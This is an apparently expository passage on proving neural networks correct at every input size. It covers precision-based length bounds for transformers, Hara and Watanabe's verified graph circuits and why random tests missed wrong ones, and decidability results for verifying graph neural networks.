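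Their proof is a simulation argument. Given two transformers and a long string, they construct a short string on which each transformer gives nearly the same output as on the long one. If the two transformers nearly agree on all short strings, they must therefore nearly agree on the long string as well. For one layer, agreement to within ε at all lengths up to N implies agreement to within a constant multiple of ε everywhere, where N is proportional to the larger of

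2^(p/γ) and W^2 Δ^7 s^6 τ^2 / ε^2.

Here p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest nonzero gap between two attention scores. W measures the size of the weights, s is the number of symbols in the alphabet, Δ is the period of the position codes, and τ is how far back attention can depend on relative position.

The exponential term comes from rounding. In a limit transformer, a position whose score is γ below the highest gets at most N^(−γ) times as much weight. This rounds to 0 once it is below 2^(−p), which is guaranteed when the length N exceeds 2^(p/γ). Attention becomes a plain average over the top-scoring positions only beyond that length, and a short string can imitate such an average. With p = 16 bits and γ = 0.5, the term is 2^32, or about 4.3 billion symbols. The other term is also large for a realistic alphabet. With 26 letters and ε = 0.1, it is 31 billion even if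 W, Δ and τ are all 1.

For two layers, Izzo and colleagues assume unlimited precision and draw the short string at random from a suitable distribution. The length that suffices again grows with the size of the weights.

### Transformers with fixed precision

If the precision is also fixed inside attention, a transformer can count only up to some limit, and we can compute a length such that testing every input up to it amounts to a proof. Yang and colleagues prove that this length is at most exponential in the size of the transformer. They translate the transformer into a formula that refers to the past only through statements of the form "at some earlier position, this was true". The formula can be exponentially larger than the transformer, but if any string satisfies it, then so does a string whose length is polynomial in the size of the formula.

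In the worst case, the test length has to grow exponentially with the precision. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly the strings with at least 2^p a's. With p = 20, testing all strings of fewer than 1,048,576 symbols could not distinguish this transformer from one that rejects everything.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give an explicit formula. Their transformers use ordinary softmax attention and no position codes, and every calculation is rounded to a fixed set of F numbers. Take a learned transformer with L_1 layers, vectors of width D_1 and attention heads of width d_1, and a target transformer with L_2, D_2 and d_2, where the learned one is at least as large in every respect. Let s be the number of symbols in the alphabet and define

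A = r (L_1 D_1 F^(d_1 + 1) + L_2 D_2 F^(d_2 + 1)) + 1

B = the binomial coefficient (r L_1 + s choose s)

C = the smaller of A and B.

The constant r depends on the number format. It is large enough that adding r copies of any positive value always makes the sum overflow. If the two transformers give the same outputs on all strings of up to C symbols, they give the same outputs on every string.

Because sums overflow after r copies, attention in these transformers can only detect facts such as "at least three earlier positions met this condition", with counts up to r. Once such a fact is true, it stays true for the rest of the string. The proof relies on this property, which means that a finite automaton that reads the string and checks whether the two transformers disagree never returns to a state it has left.

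Every symbol in the shortest string on which they disagree must move the automaton to a new state, because deleting a symbol that didn't would leave a shorter string on which they still disagree. The string is therefore no longer than the longest possible chain of new states, and A and B are both upper limits on the length of that chain. This is why the bound can be much smaller than one based on the number of states.

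### Random tests at a sufficient length

Checking every string up to length C is rarely possible, but the same structure makes random tests informative about longer strings. Let K be at least

s (C + ln(1/ε) + √(ln²(1/ε) + 2C ln(1/ε))).

Suppose the two transformers disagree on at most a fraction ε of all strings of up to K symbols, with every string weighted equally. Henry and colleagues prove that they then disagree on less than a fraction 3ε of the strings up to any greater maximum length.

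If the automaton can leave its current state, at least one of the s symbols makes it leave, so a random symbol does this with probability at least 1/s. The automaton can change state at most C times, so after somewhat more than sC random symbols, it has almost certainly reached a state it can never leave. Further symbols then don't affect whether the transformers have disagreed.

This also explains why long training strings can help more than many short ones. The theorem's limit on the error is inversely proportional to the product of the number of training strings and the probability of at least C successes in K trials, each with a 1/s chance of success. For C = 45 and two symbols, this probability is about 3 × 10^-14 at K = 45 and 54 percent at K = 90. Doubling the length from 45 to 90 therefore lowers the limit as much as multiplying the number of strings by 19 trillion.

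Henry and colleagues tested the prediction on transformers trained in the ordinary way, in single precision, with ten random seeds per setting. They kept only runs with perfect training accuracy and tested those networks on strings five times as long as the training strings. In one task, the network had to report whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared. For a fixed total number of training symbols, fewer but longer strings could give much higher accuracy. This is plausible because all 15 letters appear in only about one in 335,000 random strings of length 15, but in 60 percent of random strings of length 50. Longer strings also reduced the number of examples needed in two other tasks, one involving alternating blocks of letters and the other recalling which letters had followed the current one.

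In the experiments, more complex targets required more and longer strings, which agrees with the theory. The size of the learned network mattered less than the bounds suggest. The results support the theory broadly, but not its exact numbers, because it assumes an idealized learner and exact agreement of the outputs.

### How long the tests would have to be

The formula for C gives very different lengths for different number formats. The table covers two-layer transformers with two input symbols and heads of width 2 or more, for which B is the smaller bound. Its last column gives the length K for ε = 1 percent.

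| Numbers available | r | C | Strings of up to C symbols | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers from −3 to 3 | 4 | 45 | 7 × 10^13 | 141 |
| Whole numbers from −127 to 127 | 128 | 33,153 | about 10^9,980 | 67,421 |
| Half precision | 1.1 × 10^12 | 2.4 × 10^24 | – | 4.8 × 10^24 |

With whole numbers from −3 to 3, an exhaustive test would take about 20 hours at a billion strings per second, and passing it would prove the network correct for inputs of every length. With one layer instead of two, C falls to 15, and testing 65,535 strings is enough. But such a coarse number format can hardly express anything useful.

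With whole numbers from −127 to 127, which fit in 8 bits, exhaustive testing is infeasible but random testing is feasible. If a network made no errors on 300 random strings of up to 67,421 symbols, the 3/N rule would give 95 percent confidence that its error rate at that length is below 1 percent. The theorem would then guarantee an error rate below 3 percent at every greater length, where the 3/N rule alone gives no guarantee. The theorem's guarantee is for uniformly random strings, so a network can still be wrong on every string of a rare kind, as the adders were on long carries.

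In half precision, even a single test string would need more than 10^24 symbols. The theorem also makes the unrealistic assumption that adding enough copies of a positive number always causes an overflow. In half precision, a sum that adds 1s one at a time stalls at 2,048. Henry and colleagues say that their results do not yet give realistic numbers for specific models, and they suggest that strongly rounded networks might be the place to look for them. They also prove that any bound on the chain of states must grow at least in proportion to the number of values in the format and to the number of layers, so better proofs can reduce the lengths only so far.

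The guarantee also does not cover most of the tasks in earlier sections, because it requires a target that a fixed-precision transformer can compute exactly at every length. This excludes a^n b^n, balanced brackets and majority. For a transformer precise enough to count without limit, no general formula for C exists, by the theorem of Yang and colleagues, so a proof has to use the structure of the particular network.

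## Circuits for graphs of any size: zero test errors against proof

A graph consists of nodes and edges between them. Like a string, it can have any size, so a network that accepts every graph has infinitely many possible inputs. Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, trained small circuits on fourteen graph and family-tree tasks, tested each one, and tried to prove it correct on graphs of every size. Of the 108 circuits without a test error, 97 are provably correct, two are wrong and nine remain undecided.

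### The tasks and the circuits

In the graph tasks, edges have a direction and some nodes are red. A circuit must determine, for example, whether a node has exactly two outgoing edges, or whether a path of at most six edges leads from one node to another. In the family tasks, the nodes are people, and the circuit must determine who has a sister or who is whose uncle from the father, mother, son and daughter relations.

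Ten of the tasks come from *Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019), which reports "perfect generalization" on them. The evidence was 100 percent accuracy on randomly generated cases with up to 100 objects, not a proof.

Hara and Watanabe's circuits apply the same weights at every node, or at every pair of nodes if the question is about pairs. Each node holds four numbers, each +1 or −1. In each round, it collects signals from other nodes, such as whether any neighbour has a +1 in a given position, or a count of such neighbours, capped at 8. A network with at most 12 hidden sigmoid units turns these signals into four new numbers, and a threshold sets each to +1 or −1. After one or two rounds, the answer is yes if a weighted sum of the four numbers is zero or more. The threshold removes small errors in every round, as in the finite-state networks of Omlin and Giles.

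The training data for each task were 1,024 random structures, 256 each with 10, 20, 30 and 40 objects. Some circuits could also use the outputs of circuits already proved correct. For instance, the circuit for paths of up to six edges builds on those for two and four.

### From the weights to a formula

The first step of the proof is to find a logical formula that the circuit computes. The software divides all possible inputs into finitely many cases and, for each case, calculates an interval containing the possible values of each number in the circuit. It rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding errors can't invalidate the result. If the final interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the answer for that case is certain.

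Proving one of the circuits for "has a father" correct requires checking only two cases. At the start, all four numbers are +1 for everybody. A person with a father then collects a signal of σ(4) − 1/2, or about 0.482, and a person without one collects 0. Neither value depends on the size of the family tree.

| | No father | Father |
|---|---|---|
| Signal collected | 0 | 0.482 |
| First number, before and after the threshold | 7.64 → +1 | 7.73 → +1 |
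| Second number | 3.60 → +1 | 5.92 → +1 |
| Third number | 0.0047 → +1 | −8.01 → −1 |
| Fourth number | 0.15 → +1 | −7.12 → −1 |
| Final weighted sum | −8.44 → no | 15.39 → yes |

The circuit therefore computes the formula "there is a y who is the father of x", for family trees of every size.

The circuit is less robust than its final sums, which are far from zero, suggest. When there is no father, the third number is only 0.0047 above its threshold. If it came out as −1, the final sum would be about +1.1 and the circuit would wrongly answer yes. Ordinary rounding errors are much smaller than 0.0047, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't account for them.

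Counting neighbours needs more cases, but still finitely many. Each neighbour that counts adds about 0.482 to a sum capped at 8, so the sum reaches the cap at the 17th. One case for each count from 0 to 16, plus one for 17 or more, covers nodes with any number of neighbours.

The resulting formula can be much longer than necessary. All ten circuits for "has an edge to a red node" compute the same rule, but the software's first formulas for them ranged from 34 to 355,428 characters. One of the shorter formulas treats red and non-red nodes as separate cases, even though the condition is the same in both.

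### From the formula to the target

The second step proves that the formula agrees with the target rule, though the two can look different. For paths of up to six edges, the target rule requires either a path of up to four edges, or a path of up to four edges followed by a path of up to two. The first circuit that passed puts the shorter part first. This is equally correct, because a path of five or six edges can be split after its second edge as well as after its fourth.

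To prove an equivalence like this, the software replaces references to earlier circuits with their proved formulas and then shows that each side implies the other. Suppose some graph, perhaps with a million nodes, satisfies the first formula but not the second. The first formula is true there because of a few particular nodes and edges. Deleting everything else keeps it true and keeps the second formula false, because the second only requires certain nodes and edges to exist, and a deletion cannot create any. So if there is a counterexample, there is one with no more nodes than the first formula has variables.

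The software can check all of these small graphs, so here too a finite check amounts to a proof. With three variables and one colour there are at most 40 graphs, because there are five ways to choose which variables stand for the same node and at most eight ways to colour the nodes.

The argument works for a condition such as "x is not red", because the remaining nodes keep their colours, but not for "there is no edge from x to y", because deleting an edge can make that true. The rules for family trees must also stay true after deletion, as "nobody has two fathers" does but "everybody has a mother" would not. For formulas about the number of outgoing edges, the software instead compares the two truth tables up to the largest number in either formula.

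### 108 perfect scores and 96 proofs

Hara and Watanabe made ten training attempts for each task, 140 in all. The table shows the verdicts at the end of the experiment.

| Task | No test errors | Proved correct | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks with ten proofs each | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Grandparent | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncle | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Maternal great-uncle | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
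| Path of at most six edges | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Exactly one outgoing edge | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Exactly two outgoing edges | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Sister | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Brother | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 108 | 96 | 18 | 26 |

"No test errors" here means no errors on the validation or test data, which included graphs of up to 500 nodes. All 96 circuits proved correct had no test errors. All 18 circuits with counterexamples had also made errors on this data, so up to this point the proofs had not exposed any faulty circuit that the tests had missed.

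The other twelve circuits with perfect scores were undecided. Hara and Watanabe later settled the three that count outgoing edges. Two were wrong. The third was correct, but its formula contained a superfluous condition on how many nodes are identical to x. That number is always 1, and substituting it reduces the formula to "x has exactly two outgoing edges". Of the nine still undecided, five are for sister, two for brother and two for maternal great-uncle.

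Between 2 and 11 of the 108 circuits with perfect scores are wrong, or roughly 2 to 10 percent. Ordinary training would probably give different figures, because when a circuit failed the check, Hara and Watanabe trained it further with a penalty for values close to a threshold, and removed connections to make a proof easier.

### Why the tests missed the error

One of the two wrong circuits computes the rule "x has exactly one outgoing edge, and some node in the graph is not red". The other computes the same rule with two edges instead of one. The condition about red nodes is unrelated to the task. It matters only when every node is red, and then both circuits always answer no.

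In the random graphs, each node was red with probability 0.25. The smallest graphs had ten nodes, so about one in a million of them (1 in 4^10) would be entirely red. The validation and test sets together contained 256 graphs of this size, so the chance that any of them was all red was about 1 in 4,100. The training set had another 256, so the superfluous condition almost certainly did not hurt the circuit's performance in training either.

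Larger test graphs make this error harder to find, because they are even less likely to be all red. A separate search for counterexamples used graphs of 50 to 500 nodes and had practically no chance of finding it. A few hundred two-node graphs would probably have revealed it. About one in 60 of those generated by the same random process has two red nodes and at least one edge, which is enough to expose the error in the first circuit.

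Large graphs can also make a test too easy. In the task about paths of up to six edges, the ten circuits' average accuracy rose from 81 percent on graphs with 10 nodes to 100 percent on graphs with 500, even though eight of the circuits were wrong. The probability of an edge varied between 0 and 0.3 from graph to graph, so a node in a 500-node graph had about 75 outgoing edges on average. In the test graphs of this size, every node could reach every other within six edges. All 9,980,000 correct answers were therefore yes, so a program that always answers yes would also have scored 100 percent.

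By contrast, only 2 of the 20,000 correct answers for "exactly two outgoing edges" at 500 nodes were yes, so always answering no would have scored 99.99 percent.

### Four kinds of checker

In a smaller experiment, Hara and Watanabe varied the checker. The circuits had to learn one of two rules about a pair of different nodes x and y: whether there is an edge from y to x (reversal), or whether there is an edge in either direction (symmetrization). The training data were a single random graph with three nodes. A checker examined the circuit after every 200 training steps, up to 600, and training stopped if it accepted. The four checkers were

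- an exact checker that reveals the target formula
- an exact checker that keeps the formula hidden and returns only a verdict and a counterexample
- a partial checker that tests general properties, for instance that adding edges never turns a yes into a no
- a finite checker that compares the circuit with the target on eight fixed graphs of four nodes.

Repeating this with ten random seeds, on two tasks, and with and without the counterexamples added to the training data made 160 runs. The table shows the results out of ten for the runs with counterexamples added.

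| Checker | Reversal: accepted | Reversal: correct | Symmetrization: accepted | Symmetrization: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, formula visible | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Exact, formula hidden | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Partial | 10 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Finite | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Without the added counterexamples, the exact checkers accepted only 5 and 2 circuits, so counterexamples help training as well as checking. The partial checker accepted 12 wrong rules, because even a circuit that always gives the same answer has all the properties it tests. The finite checker accepted 2 wrong rules for reversal, but it led to more correct circuits for symmetrization than the exact checkers did, perhaps because its counterexamples happened to be more useful for training.

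For these two tasks, checking 16 cases is enough for an exact check. The formulas depend on only four facts about a pair of nodes x and y: whether there is an edge from x to y, whether there is one from y to x, whether x is red, and whether y is red. These yes-or-no facts have 2^4 = 16 possible combinations, and every pair of nodes in every graph has one of them. A formula that agrees with the target in all 16 cases therefore agrees with it on graphs of any size.

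The finite checker's eight graphs contain 96 ordered pairs of nodes. Since it accepted two wrong rules, at least one of the 16 combinations must have been missing from those pairs. Checking the 16 combinations directly would have been shorter and conclusive. But this works only if the formula depends on nothing except those four facts, which the first step of the proof has to establish. The two wrong circuits in the main experiment depended on the colour of nodes anywhere in the graph.

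### Limits of the method

The target rule has to be known in advance. Anyone who has the formula could run it as a program, and Hara and Watanabe say that comparison still needs to be made. Training adds a numerical circuit that later circuits can build on.

The proofs apply to exact arithmetic and rely on the checking software being correct. The software can fail to prove that a correct circuit is correct, as it did with the one for two outgoing edges. Of the 26 undecided circuits, 23 had formulas with negations that the second step can't handle. Better software could settle some of these, but not every possible case, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary first-order formulas agree on all finite structures.

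### Other proofs for graphs of any size

In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) had already proved trained networks correct by checking a finite number of cases. Their networks carry out known algorithms, such as those for finding shortest paths. Every node and edge is in one of finitely many states, and each node receives exactly one message per step. Edge lengths can be any numbers, but they affect a node's state only through comparisons. The researchers could therefore check that the network makes the same transition as the algorithm for every combination of state and message.

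The networks, trained on graphs of up to 16 nodes, made no errors in tests on graphs of up to 1,600. On graphs of 1,600 nodes, a conventional network for shortest paths got 84.5 percent of the nodes right but did not get any whole graph right. The method relied on training data that included the algorithm's intermediate steps. Without those steps, networks for breadth-first search never reached a perfect validation score.

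For shortest paths, a low training loss can guarantee that a network is accurate on graphs of every size. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, studied networks in which each node takes a minimum over its neighbours, as in the standard Bellman–Ford algorithm. Their loss is the error on a specific set of small graphs plus a penalty for each nonzero weight. If this loss is within a sufficiently small ε of its minimum, the network's distances on every graph are within a factor of 1 ± Mε of those from a fixed number of Bellman–Ford steps, where M is the number of reachable nodes in the training graphs. Their experiments used a smoother penalty instead. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) gives a similar guarantee with a simpler training set and a differentiable penalty.

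### Which graph networks an algorithm can verify

In a standard graph neural network, each node updates its numbers using the sum of its neighbours' numbers. Some also use a sum over all nodes. The basic verification question is whether the network accepts at least one graph, because a question such as "does it ever accept a node with more than three blue neighbours?" can usually be put in this form.

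Sälzer and Lange proved in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2022) that no algorithm can answer such questions for all networks that classify whole graphs of any size. For more restricted networks, small differences in design determine whether an algorithm exists. The table combines results from *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024), *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) and the overview in *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, 2026). In all these cases, node labels come from a finite set.

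| Sums over | Arithmetic | Activation function | Does the network accept any graph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neighbours | exact | ReLU | undecidable |
| neighbours | exact | ReLU capped at 1 | PSPACE-complete |
| neighbours and all nodes in the same layer | exact | ReLU capped at 1 | undecidable |
| neighbours | fixed number of bits | any | PSPACE-complete |
| neighbours and all nodes | fixed number of bits | any | NEXPTIME-complete |

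All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. For NEXPTIME-complete problems, this is provably unavoidable.

Limiting the number of neighbours also makes the question decidable for networks that classify single nodes, even if the labels can be arbitrary fractions. But Sälzer, using an idea proposed by GPT-6 Astra, proved that the question is still NEXPTIME-complete when each node has at most three neighbours. The difficulty comes from the labels, because a single fraction can encode the contents of a Turing machine's tape.

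Hara and Watanabe avoid the undecidable cases by letting their checker sometimes give no answer. Chernobrovkin and colleagues suggest searching only for counterexamples with a limited number of nodes, which makes the problem NP-complete. Such a search would have found the all-red graphs, but if it finds nothing, larger graphs remain unchecked.
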